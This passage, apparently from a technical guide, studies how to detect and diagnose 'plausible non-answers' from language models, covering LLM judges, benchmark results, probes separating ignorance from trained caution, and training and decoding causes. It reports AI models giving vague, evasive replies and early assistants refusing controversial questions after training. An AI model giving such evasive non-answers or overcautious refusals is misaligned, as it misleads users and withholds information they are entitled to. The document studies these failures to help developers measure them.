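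TeleAI had its model predict the finer label in stages, with extra guidance on the labels it tends to confuse, and then derived the clarity level from that label. Four of the top seven teams predicted the finer label first. A developer could similarly have a judge classify what a response does (generalizes, changes the subject, admits ignorance) before it decides whether the response is a non-answer.

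In this contest, prompted language models beat small trained classifiers. The best scores from these older, smaller classifiers were 0.81 on the three levels and 0.50 on the nine labels. The teams had only about 3,400 training examples, and their classifiers were mostly much smaller than Eva-4B, which may explain why the result seems to contradict *EvasionBench*. Training a classifier is probably worthwhile for a developer who can label tens of thousands of responses; otherwise, prompting is the better choice.

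The models were poor at recognising "general" and "deflection", the two labels nearest to a plausible non-answer, but this is not visible in their average scores. Tran Tan and Dinh Thien published scores for each label from their best system, which used Grok-4-Fast on 308 pairs. *Prompt-Based Clarity Evaluation and Topic Detection in Political Question Answering* (Prahallad, Choudarypally and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for each label from GPT-5.2 on about 2,000 pairs.

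| Label | F1, Grok-4-Fast (Tran Tan and Dinh Thien) | F1, GPT-5.2 (Prahallad and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| General | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Deflection | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Declining to answer | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Claims ignorance | 0.82 | 0.55 |

Both models were much better at spotting open refusals and admissions of ignorance than at spotting generalities. The GPT-5.2 figures may be lower partly because the prompt included the whole interview question, whereas annotators had judged each part separately. Some of the confusion between categories doesn't matter for finding non-answers, since a response labeled "deflection" instead of "general" is still flagged as a non-answer.

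The serious mistake is to label an empty reply as clear. In Kawada's error analysis, which used the model GLM-4.7, 42 of 76 errors were ambivalent replies that the system had accepted as clear. Syed and Pedersen (2026), in *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, found that their small classifier tended to accept a reply that contained one concrete claim and to mark down a direct reply that began with "I believe". It also tended to misclassify replies in which a speaker declined to comment but offered last year's numbers.

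### Asking a judge to quote the cause

In the last stage, an LLM judge reads the question and the response. It first writes down the foil, then copies out the sentence that names the cause, or writes "none" if there isn't one. It also records whether that cause separates the fact from the foil. If there is a reference answer, the judge compares the copied sentence with it.

Having the judge quote the sentence that answers the question makes its verdict easy to audit. A program can confirm that the sentence appears in the response, and a reviewer can read one sentence instead of the whole response. For the airliner non-answer, the judge must either write "none" or quote "Flying faster would be costly and technically complex" as the cause, which a reviewer can recognize as a mistake.

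The contest offers some indirect support for narrow instructions of this kind. Prahallad and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to identify what information was requested and then decide whether the reply supplied it. That raised its accuracy on the three clarity levels only from 59% to 60%, and adding worked examples brought it to 64%. Kawada used a narrower instruction. When GLM-4.7 was unsure about a reply it had labeled ambivalent, a second prompt told it to check whether the first substantive sentence answered the question. This raised macro-F1 from 56% to 71% but lowered accuracy from 78% to 72%, because the second check also upgraded replies that were ambivalent. The choice of prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. GPT-5.2 scored 0.85 in the contest with Kawada's extra checks, but 0.74 with the plainer prompt in *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026). Neither system had to quote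 a sentence, so the benefit of that rule is still unmeasured.

A judge can also quote the wrong sentence. *CLEAR-3K* (Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar, 2025) tests whether language models can tell a statement that explains a fact from one that is merely true and related. It contains 3,008 pairs of statements, each an assertion and a possible reason, from textbooks, exams and other teaching materials for grades 9 to 12. In one pair, the assertion is that the cerebellum coordinates movement, and the possible reason is that the medulla controls coughing, sneezing and vomiting. Both statements are true and about the brain, but the second doesn't explain the first.

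The reason explains the assertion in 1,177 pairs. In another 718, both statements are true but the reason doesn't explain the assertion, and in the remaining pairs one statement is false. The researchers asked 21 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, for a yes or no answer on each pair. The results below are for pairs in which both statements are true.

| Model | Accepts real explanations | Rejects true statements that don't explain | Correlation score |
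|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 12% | 87% | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 85% | 64% | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 27% | 73% | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 87% | 66% | 0.55 |
| Qwen3, 14B | 80% | 76% | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 93% | 36% | 0.37 |
| Phi-4, 14B | 78% | 78% | 0.55 |

The Phi-4 row uses the figures in the paper's main results table. The counts in another table of the same paper work out to 89% and 67% for that model, so at least one of the tables is wrong.

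The last column is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TP + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of explanations the model correctly accepted (938 for Qwen3-14B), and FN is the number it wrongly rejected (237). TN is the number of non-explanations it correctly rejected (546), and FP is the number it wrongly accepted (169). The formula gives 0.55 for these counts, and no model in the study scored higher.

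Liu and colleagues conclude that small models are too sceptical and large ones too ready to accept. This describes the Llama and Qwen2.5 families well, but the others less well. The smallest Gemma model tested rejected as few non-explanations as the largest, and the Qwen3 models show no steady trend. Still, several of the largest models accepted a third or more of the non-explanations. A judge that did the same would accept many plausible non-answers, which are usually true and on topic.

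The models were much better at detecting falsehood. Qwen3-14B rejected 94% of the pairs that contained a false statement, compared with 76% of those in which both statements were true. A judge that is good at catching hallucinations may therefore not be good at catching non-answers.

Liu and colleagues attribute Qwen3-14B's errors to shared vocabulary. The statements it wrongly accepted had an average similarity to the assertion of 0.580, compared with 0.547 for those it rightly rejected. That difference is less than half the standard deviation within either group, so similarity can explain only some of the errors. Real explanations also tend to resemble what they explain, which makes similarity a weak clue.

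*CLEAR-3K* tested models from 2024 and 2025 and left out the large commercial ones, so its 0.55 result doesn't show what current judges can do. A developer can rerun the test on a new judge in an afternoon because each item needs only a yes or no. Biology and physics were the hardest subjects and economics the easiest, so it makes sense to look at the results for each subject separately.

*CommonWhy* (Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner, 2026) tests somewhat newer models and has them write explanations instead of recognising them. It contains 15,000 why-questions about particular people, places and events, each with one or more accepted causes. One question is why the German politician Katarina Barley wouldn't need a visa to travel to the UK, and the accepted causes include German citizenship and diplomatic status. GPT-4o judges whether a free-text answer is logically equivalent to at least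 one accepted cause, regardless of wording.

OpenAI's o3 did best, with about 68% correct, and GPT-5.1 got between 57% and 60%. Toroghi and colleagues also computed several older measures that compare the wording or meaning of an answer with the reference. Gemini 2.5 Flash came first among the main models on most of these, so a developer who relied on them would have picked it over better models, even though the judge marked only 44 to 46% of its answers correct.

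Of these methods, grading against a list of causes comes closest to detecting non-answers, since "costly and complex" doesn't match any specific cause. But *CommonWhy* counts both wrong causes and empty replies as incorrect, so the judge would have to record which it found. The lists are also incomplete because *CommonWhy* kept only those additional causes that two annotators had found independently, so a correct but unlisted cause would be marked incorrect. The paper doesn't report how often GPT-4o agrees with human graders.

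Toroghi and colleagues checked facts separately. They took each answer the judge had accepted, broke it into small claims, looked these up in Wikidata and Wikipedia, and computed the share that had support. The accepted answers often contained unsupported claims.

### Why most flags can be wrong

A detector that looks accurate in testing can be wrong about most of the responses it flags. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000,000 responses to why-questions and 5% of them are non-answers. A detector that catches 80% of the non-answers and wrongly flags 10% of the other responses will flag 40,000 non-answers and 95,000 other responses, so only about 30% of its flags are correct. Suppose a second check of the flagged responses catches 90% of the non-answers and wrongly confirms 10% of the rest. That leaves 36,000 non-answers and 9,500 other responses, so about 79% of the remaining flags are correct.

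| | Non-answers | Other responses | Share that are non-answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All responses | 50,000 | 950,000 | 5% |
| First detector flags | 40,000 | 95,000 | 30% |
| Second check confirms | 36,000 | 9,500 | 79% |

Only 30% of the first detector's flags are correct, because it also flags a tenth of the other responses, which outnumber non-answers by 19 to 1. The second check raises this to 79% but misses another 4,000 non-answers, so the two checks together miss 14,000 of the 50,000.

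Real detectors may do worse than the one in this example. In Kawada's analysis, GLM-4.7 with both of its extra checks correctly labelled 77% of the ambivalent replies and wrongly labelled 25% of the others as ambivalent. Two-thirds of the replies in that set were ambivalent, so 86% of its "ambivalent" verdicts were right. If only 5% of the replies had been ambivalent and the error rates had stayed the same, about 14% of those verdicts would have been right. *EvasionBench* has equal numbers of all three levels, so its scores are a poor guide to precision on ordinary traffic. According to an earlier study that Ma and colleagues cite, about 11% of analysts' questions in real earnings calls get a non-answer.

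If the aim is to count non-answers and not to find them, there is a correction for false alarms:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

The first detector flags 13.5% of all responses, and (13.5 − 10) / (80 − 10) recovers the true 5%. This correction is accurate only if the error rates used in it are accurate. If the false-alarm rate were really 12%, the detector would flag 15.4% of responses, and a developer who still assumed 10% would estimate the share of non-answers at 7.7%. Labeling 1,000 random responses by hand is a better way to estimate the overall share, and the result would usually be within about 1.4 percentage points of the truth.

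Detectors are more useful for finding examples and for comparing topics or versions of a model, but these comparisons can also mislead. If a new version hedges more, a detector that mistakes hedging for evasion will flag more non-answers even if every response answers the question. Developers should therefore measure the false-alarm rate again for each version.

### Why a second judge helps less than it should

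The second check reached 79% precision only because its errors were independent of the first detector's. It repeated just one in ten of the first detector's false alarms. If it had repeated a third of them, about 31,700 wrong flags would have survived alongside the 36,000 right ones, and precision would have been 53%.

The models often misclassify the same replies. Only 10.5% of Eva-4B's errors were unique to it, and 33.6% were errors that five or six of the top models made. Some of this overlap arose because Eva-4B learned from labels produced by Claude and Gemini, which were also in the comparison. Ma and colleagues also suspect that many of the shared errors involve replies that people would disagree about.

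Judges can also share errors because they respond to the same cues. A hedge can make a direct answer look evasive to several models, and a concrete detail can make an empty reply look informative. Two judges given the same prompt and the same faulty reference answer will also repeat the reference's mistakes, even if the models are very different.

Judges don't all make the same mistakes. Tran Tan and Dinh Thien found that Grok-4-Fast and DeepSeek-V3.2 had nearly the same macro-F1 but differed significantly in which replies they got right. Judges can also differ in leniency. On the 3,645 replies where the first two labels in *EvasionBench* conflicted, Claude Opus 4.5 called 53% direct, while GPT-5.2 called 57% intermediate. When Ma and colleagues randomized the order in which a judge saw the two labels, the share of cases in which Claude's label won rose from 63.5% to 68.6%.

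A second check adds most when it uses different information from the first. A response that repeats the question can fool a specificity score, but it is less likely to fool a judge that compares it with a list of known causes. That judge may reject a correct cause that is missing from its list but that a person who knows the subject would recognise. To measure how much a second check adds, a developer can hand-label a few hundred responses that the first one flagged and count how many of its false alarms the second one repeats. The second check's error rate on ordinary responses doesn't measure this. When trained people disagree about a response, adding a third or fourth judge won't settle whether it is a non-answer.

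## How to tell ignorance and deliberate caution from empty answers

A detector can identify a plausible non-answer, but not why the model gave it. The model may lack information about the cause it was asked to explain, its developer may have trained it to be cautious, or it may have the information and not state it. Each case needs a different fix. A model that lacks the information needs a search tool, or training to say when it lacks the information. A cautious model needs a better rule for when to hold back and how to tell the user that it is doing so. If the model has the information but leaves it out, giving it more won't help, and the developer has to change what training rewards.

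For practical purposes, a model has information about a cause if it gives or recognises that cause more often than chance under some wording of the question. A tester can check this by asking more questions, without examining the model's internals.

### Four probes

Four kinds of question help narrow down the source. The tester should turn off web search, which would supply the cause, and remove any developer's instructions, because the developer may have asked for vague answers.

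The simplest test is a follow-up question that asks for the mechanism. After the airliner non-answer, the tester might ask, "What exactly gets more expensive, and what physical effect makes it so?" The question must not name the cause, because a tester who asks whether drag is involved learns only whether the model will agree. Asking for detail can also lead the model to make things up, so the tester has to check the reply against a reference answer.

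In a fresh conversation, the tester then offers the cause among several options. With four options, a model that makes a new random guess on each trial would get 10 or more of 20 trials right only about 1.4% of the time. But a model that doesn't know the cause may instead pick the same option every time because of its wording, so the tester should change the wrong options as well as their order. Most of the wrong options should be true statements, such as the fact that Concorde served a small market, because Liu and colleagues' results on textbook statements suggest that models reject falsehoods much more reliably than true statements that explain nothing.

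Resampling means asking the original question many times, each time in a fresh conversation. If a share p of the model's responses contains the cause, the chance that n responses all miss it is:

P(no response contains the cause) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a cause appears in 5% of responses, there is about an 8% chance that 50 samples will all miss it. If the wrong responses give different causes, such as a treaty, noise and passenger comfort, the model is probably guessing. If they use nearly the same general wording every time, it is more likely to be following a habit.

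The last probe is a matched question, which has the same form as the original and asks about the same kind of cause, but on a harmless subject. If the model explains the harmless case but stays vague about the sensitive one, the subject probably caused the vagueness.

| Probe | Lacks the cause | Trained to be cautious | Has the cause but didn't state it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand the mechanism | Repeats itself, admits ignorance or invents | Declines or stays general | Gives the cause |
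| Offer options | Does no better than chance | Chooses correctly or declines to choose | Chooses correctly |
| Ask 50 times | Guesses vary and are mostly wrong | Similar general wording nearly every time | Cause appears in some responses |
| Ask a matched question | Depends on whether it has that cause | Gives the cause | Often gives another non-answer |

### Two worked examples

One politically sensitive question is why many younger people in China don't know about the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989. A sample response in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, attributes this to government censorship that keeps the event out of newspapers, history textbooks and the internet. A plausible non-answer would be, "Awareness of historical events varies between generations and reflects many social and educational factors."

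A harmless match is the question of why many younger Americans can't read cursive, which has a similar kind of cause because many schools stopped teaching it. The airliner question is already harmless, so its match only needs a similar mechanism. One candidate is the question of why cargo ships don't sail twice as fast. A ship's hull makes waves, and the resistance from them rises steeply with speed.

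Suppose a model produced these invented results:

| Probe | Airliner question | Tiananmen question |
|---|---|---|
| Demand the mechanism | Describes shock waves and drag | "Many influences shape historical memory." |
| Offer options, 20 trials | 19 correct | 18 correct |
| Ask 50 times | Cause in 9 responses | Cause in none |
| Ask a matched question | "Faster ships would be expensive to run." | Says that schools dropped cursive |
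| Likely source | Has the cause but didn't state it | Trained caution |

The model can explain airliner speeds, since it does so when pressed and sometimes without being pressed. It is also vague about ships, so the fault isn't limited to aircraft. In the Tiananmen case, it recognises censorship as the cause but never volunteers it, although it readily explains a similar gap in what young Americans learned.

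If the model had chosen censorship in only 5 of 20 trials, ignorance would be the better explanation. But a developer or a government may have caused that ignorance out of caution, by removing the subject from the training text. The probes can show that a model doesn't know about a cause, but they can't show who removed it.

One pair of questions also proves little. Cursive may be easier for the model simply because more people have written about it. Ten or more pairs would be safer, including some where the cause is again censorship, but by a government that no longer exists.

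This procedure is a proposal, and a developer should test it on cases where the cause is known before relying on it. To create cases of ignorance, the developer can ask about events from after the model's training data ends. To create cases of deliberate caution, the developer can instruct the model to stay general about a subject it normally explains well. If the probes can't tell these cases apart, they won't be reliable on real traffic.

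### What models do when they don't know

An uncertain model may keep writing without admitting its uncertainty. *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (Zhang, Das and Zhang, 2024) studies "verbosity compensation", in which a model told to be concise uses more words than the answer needs. The paper compares this to how people hesitate when unsure.

The study tested 14 models on five sets of questions whose correct answers were at most three words long. The researchers told each model to answer as concisely as possible, with a single phrase if it could, and counted any response of more than three tokens as verbose. They read verbose responses that were not fully correct and found five types.

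| Type | Question | Correct answer | Model's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | What is the size of the dataset? | 3029 | "It is very large" |
| Repeating the question | Which genus has more species, Dracula or Pistacia? | Dracula | "Pistacia has more species" |
| Enumerating | What costumes are the teenagers forced to wear? | Bunny costumes | "Pig, donkey, rabbit" |
| Extra detail | Which NFL player has the quickest time over 40 yards? | Jakeem Grant | "Chris Johnson 4.24 seconds" |
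| Extra formatting | What types of activities occur? | Alleged phenomena | The response in unneeded quotation marks |

"It is very large" is a small example of a plausible non-answer, because it is on topic and probably true but leaves out the number. The other types are different failures, so the overall rates don't measure how often non-answers occur.

Every model gave verbose responses on every set. Llama 3 70B had the lowest average rate, 13.62%. GPT-4o averaged 29.39%, and its highest rate was 50.40%, on questions about books and film scripts. The paper gives an average of 74.19% for Mistral 7B, but the model's five separate rates average about 54%.

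Verbose responses were also less accurate. Averaged over all models and sets, they contained about 12 percentage points less of the correct answer than concise ones. There were exceptions, such as Claude 3 Haiku, which did 9 points better on one set when it was verbose.

Zhang and colleagues measured uncertainty by perplexity, which is high when a model gives low probability to its own words. For a closed model, whose probabilities they couldn't see, they measured how much repeated responses differed. In all four models they examined, uncertainty rose with response length, rising sharply at around three tokens. They suggest that when a model is unsure, no informative word stands out as the first word of the response, so the model picks a safer word, such as one from the question, and has to keep going to finish the sentence.

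Ignorance could plausibly lead to vagueness in this way, but the evidence is a correlation, and the study's questions called for names and numbers, not explanations. A non-answer about an airliner can also be fluent and confident, so low uncertainty about the wording doesn't show that a model can identify the cause.

When the researchers gave GPT-4o the questions that Mistral had answered verbosely, the average share of verbose responses fell to 16.16%. The rates in the paper imply a share of about 15% if each model's verbosity were independent of the other's. Most of the verbosity therefore depended more on the particular model, or on chance, than on some questions being hard for both. A second model may be able to supply a cause that the first one lacks.

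Admitting ignorance is better than being vague, but models often don't do it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones, from 20 datasets. The unanswerable questions had no known answer, had a false premise, had an outdated answer, depended on opinion or left out essential information. For example, one question was how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without the dog's weight.

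For mathematics and science, the researchers took ordinary problems and deleted the information before the final question, creating closely matched pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. Their main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

Abstention recall was nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers and close to zero on a set of medical questions that lacked key facts. Larger Llama models did barely better than smaller ones. Training for step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse, by 24% on average, in the two models the researchers compared with their original versions. These reasoning models often expressed doubt in their intermediate steps but still gave a definite final answer.

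When testers can read a model's written reasoning, it can help them tell whether the model knew the answer. If the reasoning mentions shock waves but the final response mentions only cost, the model knew the cause. If the model lists guesses and then settles on "a range of factors", ignorance is more likely. This is only supporting evidence, because the written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced the response.

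*AbstentionBench* has two limits as a guide to plausible non-answers. Most of its questions are unanswerable for anyone, whereas the airliner question has an answer that a particular model may lack. The benchmark also counts uncertainty, caveats and partial answers as abstention, so a response such as "It depends on many factors" could earn credit even though it doesn't admit ignorance. Llama 3.1 8B, which judged the responses, agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

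The models are also old by now, and include GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew from ChatGPT in February 2026 according to its *Model Release Notes*. The figures are a reason to test abstention in current models, but they don't estimate it. A system prompt describing when to abstain is an easy remedy to try. In the benchmark, it raised recall in both standard and reasoning models without much needless abstention.

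### How training taught caution

Some early assistants learned evasion because raters rewarded it. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic trained an assistant on separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. When a prompt was harmful, raters looking for the less harmful reply could safely choose one that declined to engage. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues later wrote in *Constitutional AI* (2022) that the resulting assistant often refused controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request.

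Constitutional AI was an attempt to train an assistant to be harmless without being evasive, so that it would explain its objection to a harmful request. A model first answered harmful prompts, criticised its answers against written principles and revised them, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the revisions. A model then compared pairs of responses according to the principles, and these comparisons replaced human comparisons of harmlessness. When the researchers trained the assistant for too long, however, it began to add stock reassurance to its replies.

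The evasive replies in this work were mostly open refusals, so they are abstentions, not plausible non-answers. They do show that a preference for safe replies can make a model withhold things it could discuss. If later training penalizes refusals but still rewards safety, a vague reply on the same subject would meet both criteria. This last point is an inference, which the matched-question probe can test.

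### What developers now say about vagueness

Both companies' published rules reject deliberate vagueness. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) calls it "epistemic cowardice" to give vague or noncommittal answers to avoid controversy or placate people, and counts this as a breach of honesty. It also rules out misleading someone with technically true statements or selective emphasis. Claude may decline all or part of a task without giving its reasons, but it should make clear that it is not helping and must not imply that a poor answer is the best it can do.

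OpenAI's rules include examples very close to plausible non-answers. In one, a user asks for the story of Tiananmen Square, and the reply describes the square's monuments and national celebrations without mentioning the massacre. OpenAI marks this reply as a violation because it evades the point of the question. In another, a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. The correct response is yes, and "This is a complex question with many differing perspectives" is a violation.

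The *Model Spec* also ranks responses to factual questions. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A plausible non-answer has no clear place in this order. Since nothing in it is false, a lenient grader might treat it as a hedged right answer and rank it above an honest "I don't know". Developers also have to decide where to rank it when they set training scores.

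These passages come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's release notes describe two later revisions. In December 2025, the company mainly added principles for teenage users. In August 2026, it clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Neither description mentions the rules on evasion, although both refer to smaller edits.

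A company's written rules can help a tester decide whether a model's caution on a subject is deliberate, because they are evidence of what the company intends. They are weak evidence of what the model does. Anthropic says that its constitution directly shapes Claude's behaviour but that Claude's outputs may not always live up to it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as a formal framework for model behaviour, and OpenAI describes the Spec as partly a target that its models don't yet meet perfectly.

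### When holding back is justified

An assistant can have good reasons to withhold information or opinions. Anthropic says that Claude talks to many people at once, so nudging them all towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing so. By default, it wants Claude to avoid volunteering political opinions, as most professionals who deal with the public do. It also lets Claude hold back out of kindness. For example, someone facing a serious diagnosis may want to understand the illness without hearing the odds that a treatment will work. Both companies also have their assistants withhold information that would help someone make a chemical weapon.

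The argument against reticence is that silence has drawbacks and isn't neutral. Anthropic tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe, and OpenAI says refusing to discuss a polarizing subject implicitly endorses the status quo. An unnecessary refusal at least lets the user know to look elsewhere, while a vague reply looks like all there is to say.

The reasons for reticence therefore mostly justify abstaining or leaving out an opinion, not giving a plausible non-answer. An assistant can decline to judge the Chinese government and still say that censorship explains why many young people haven't heard of the massacre. Anthropic likewise asks for factually accurate and comprehensive answers on politically sensitive subjects, and for several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. If historians disagree about the causes of a war, a good response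 sets out the main explanations and how they differ, rather than saying only that "historians point to many factors."

Concealment is easiest to justify when a refusal would itself reveal something. Suppose someone hoping to confirm a weapon recipe lists three chemicals and asks whether the model knows of any use for combining them in a certain order. If the model refused only when the guess was right, each refusal would confirm the guess. OpenAI therefore wants the model to answer as if it didn't know. It also accepts "I'm not sure" when a developer has told the assistant to hide which model it runs on. In such cases the follow-up probe would wrongly suggest ignorance. This is one reason to remove developer instructions before testing, though removing them won't expose rules the model learned in training.

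Outside such cases, an assistant can usually be careful and still give a cause. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user gets dizzy on standing up and asks what is wrong. In the approved response, the assistant says that dizziness has many possible causes, then explains that blood pressure typically drops when the body is slow to adjust to standing. It lists dehydration and certain medicines among the common reasons and says when to see a doctor. OpenAI marks the flat diagnosis "You have orthostatic hypotension" as a violation.

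A harder example is a request for average SAT scores by ethnicity and parental education. The approved response gives the figures and adds that the differences reflect "a complex interplay of underlying factors", including socioeconomic status and access to good schooling. That is a reasonable caution to attach to a table of scores. If the user then asked why the scores differ, it would be a partial answer at best, because it leaves out how, and how much, each factor affects the scores.

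## Does imitating human text produce non-answers?

If a model can give a cause when pressed but leaves it out when first asked, it probably learned to leave it out during training. The first possible source to check is the text it learned to predict.

Imitation could lead to non-answers in three independent ways. First, people may write non-answers, and a model that predicts their text well will write them about as often. Second, the software that turns predictions into a reply may favour stock wording, which would make non-answers more common than in human text. Third, a model trained on answers that rely on knowledge it lacks may learn only how such answers sound.

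### How often people write non-answers

Models can copy people's mistakes. *TruthfulQA* (2021) uses the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is likely in the text a model trained on. Models could learn non-answers the same way, so it helps to know how often people give them.

The largest count comes from earnings calls. Zakolyukina and colleagues ran a phrase-matching program over about 2 million question-and-answer pairs from 2002 to 2015. It flagged non-answers to about 11% of analysts' questions. The rate was stable over time but varied by industry, from 9% in materials and energy to 13% in telecommunications and health care.

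To build the program, they had two crowd workers read each of 1,796 responses and mark any non-answers, and research assistants settled disagreements. They then wrote search patterns by hand to fit 1,296 of the responses and tested them on the other 500. The program caught 79% of the non-answers in the test set, and 59% of its flags were right. These figures and its overall accuracy of 89% imply that the human coders found non-answers in 71 of the 500 responses (14%) and that the program flagged 95 (19%). It flagged only 11% of the full collection, so the test responses were evidently not typical, and the true rate could be noticeably above or below 11%.

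More importantly for this question, the program counts only abstentions. Managers refused to disclose something in 8.2% of responses, said they were unable to answer in 3.6%, and offered to talk after the call in 0.2%. When someone asked Adobe's chief executive about the higher prices of its traditional software in Australia, he kept talking about the importance of another product, Creative Cloud. That comes much closer to a plausible non-answer, and Zakolyukina and colleagues acknowledge that their program isn't designed to catch it.

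Executives also have motives that most writers lack, and their rate of non-answers changes with those motives, so it is weak evidence of how people answer questions in general. A question that named a product or an organisation was about 6.5 percentage points more likely to get a non-answer than other questions on the same call, and the gap was wider where competition was stronger. Companies were generally more forthcoming before raising money, but shortly before selling shares or bonds, when the risk of a lawsuit is higher, they were less likely to answer questions about future performance. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, financially distressed companies, which badly needed investors, gave fewer non-answers.

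Someone answering on a public forum has no share price to protect, and can scroll past a question they can't answer. Xu, Li and Choi (2022), in *How Do We Answer Complex Questions*, looked at answers from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Crowd workers judged whether each answer properly addressed its question. They did the same for three other kinds of answer:

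| Who or what wrote the answers | Answers judged | No valid answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forum users | 1,035 | 10% |
| Trained writers who searched the web first | 100 | 1% |
| Wikipedia editors (paragraphs matched to Google searches) | 263 | 15% |
| A language model from 2021 | 193 | 31% |

The 10% for forum users is the best available estimate for ordinary writing, but it isn't a rate of plausible non-answers, because it also counts answers that wander off topic and some of the questions don't ask for a cause. But the researchers also dropped every answer of fewer than three sentences, which would exclude a reply such as "It comes down to cost."

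The rate of non-answers also varies among human texts, so a model has no single human rate to copy. The trained writers answered questions from the same forum, and only one of their 100 answers failed to address its question. The Wikipedia paragraphs did worst among the human texts because they weren't written with the question in mind and often covered only part of it. Researched answers are much better examples for fine-tuning a model than forum answers.

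If models simply copied people's rate, the language model in the last row should have failed about 10% of the time. It failed three times as often as the forum's users, although it was one of the best systems of its day for this forum's questions and its wording overlapped more with the reference answers than human answers did. But some of its answers came from versions given random passages instead of relevant ones, and the crowd workers agreed much less about its answers than about human ones. Some of the excess may therefore reflect a weak system and noisy labels, and the result can't show what a current base model would do.

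### Why the likeliest reply is often a stock one

A model that has learned people's habits exactly can still give more non-answers than people do, because the model only outputs probabilities. Separate software uses them to select the reply, and how it selects can change the rate of non-answers a great deal.

Suppose 25% of the people who answer the airliner question write "It comes down to cost". The other 75% give specific answers, but in 50 different wordings, each with a share of 1.5%. A model has learned these shares perfectly. The software then applies a temperature, a setting that makes likely options even more likely when it is below 1. At temperature T, a reply with probability pᵢ gets the new probability

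p′ᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and then rescales them all to add up to 1. Squaring turns the stock reply's 0.25 into 0.0625 and each specific reply's 0.015 into 0.000225, or 0.01125 for all 50 together. After rescaling, the stock reply's probability is 0.0625 / 0.07375, or about 85%.

| How the software picks a reply | Stock reply | Specific replies |
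|---|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 25% | 75% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.7 | 53% | 47% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.5 | 85% | 15% |
| Always taking the likeliest reply | 100% | 0% |

Three-quarters of the people gave a specific answer, but software that always picks the most likely reply would never give one. The specific answers were all worded differently, while the stock replies shared one wording, which made the stock reply more likely than any single specific answer.

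The example applies temperature to whole replies, but real software applies it to one token at a time, which can reverse the result. If all 50 specific replies began with the word "Shock", the first token would be "It" with 25% probability or "Shock" with 75%. A temperature of 0.5 would then cut the stock reply's probability to 10%, and always taking the most likely token would eliminate it. So low temperatures favour stock replies mainly when the specific answers differ from one another within the first few words. Real stock replies also vary in wording ("expensive", "not economical"), which weakens the effect.

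Researchers first noticed this problem in the chatbots of the 2010s, which were much smaller than today's. Li and colleagues trained a chatbot on film subtitles. Only 0.45% of the sentences in the subtitles contained "I don't know", yet the chatbot ranked that reply first even when they asked for its name. The mutual-information score was meant to correct for this.

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Neural Response Generation Models Prefer Universal Replies?*, argued that the trouble starts earlier, in what the model learns. A universal reply is one that suits a great many messages. Training tries to reduce a quantity called the loss, and they split the loss for a reply y to a message x into two parts:

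−log p(y | x) = −log p(S(y) | x) − log p(y | S(y), x)

S(y) is the set of words in the reply. The first part reflects how well the model picks the words, and the second reflects how well it orders them.

The first difficulty is picking the words for a reply. When someone writes, "I would add Metropolis to the list," the replies in the data praise the film, mention its director or ask whether it is based on a book. With K different good replies, the model has to spread its probability over all their words. It does best by favouring words that recur across the replies, such as "I" and "film", over words that appear once, such as "director". In the derivation, the bound on the probability of picking the right words for any one reply shrinks as K grows. Translation doesn't have this problem, because the acceptable translations of a sentence mostly use the same words and K is close to 1.

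The ordering doesn't make up for this. Wu and colleagues derive that, for a reply that isn't universal, the second part depends mainly on whether the words form a natural sentence and hardly on the message. The model therefore learns to put common words in a fluent order whatever the message is. The derivation relies on rough approximations, such as that the number of messages a universal reply fits grows in proportion to dataset size, so it is better read as an explanation than as a proof.

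They tested the idea on about 6 million exchanges from a Chinese social media site, using a modified loss:

loss = −log p(y | x) + λ max(0, γ + log p(y⁻ | x) − log p(y | x))

The reply y⁻ is drawn at random from elsewhere in the data, and λ sets the weight of the extra term. The term is zero once the real reply scores higher than the random one by at least γ. A chatbot that gives stock replies a high score for every message will keep being penalized, because the random reply is often a stock one. Three people then graded the chatbots' replies to 100 messages.

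| Method | Unusable | Usable, including stock replies | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52% | 21% | 27% |
| Ordinary training, mutual-information reranking | 52% | 20% | 28% |
| Modified loss | 48% | 15% | 36% |
| Modified loss, mutual-information reranking | 47% | 19% | 34% |

Changing the training helped far more than reranking the replies afterwards, and Wu and colleagues conclude that the fundamental fault is in how the chatbots learn, not in how they search for a reply. Their experiment supports only part of that conclusion, because every chatbot in it used beam search, which looks for high-probability replies, and none used ordinary sampling. In the worked example, switching from beam search to ordinary sampling is enough to reduce the frequency of the stock reply from 100% to 25%.

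### The "I don't know" test

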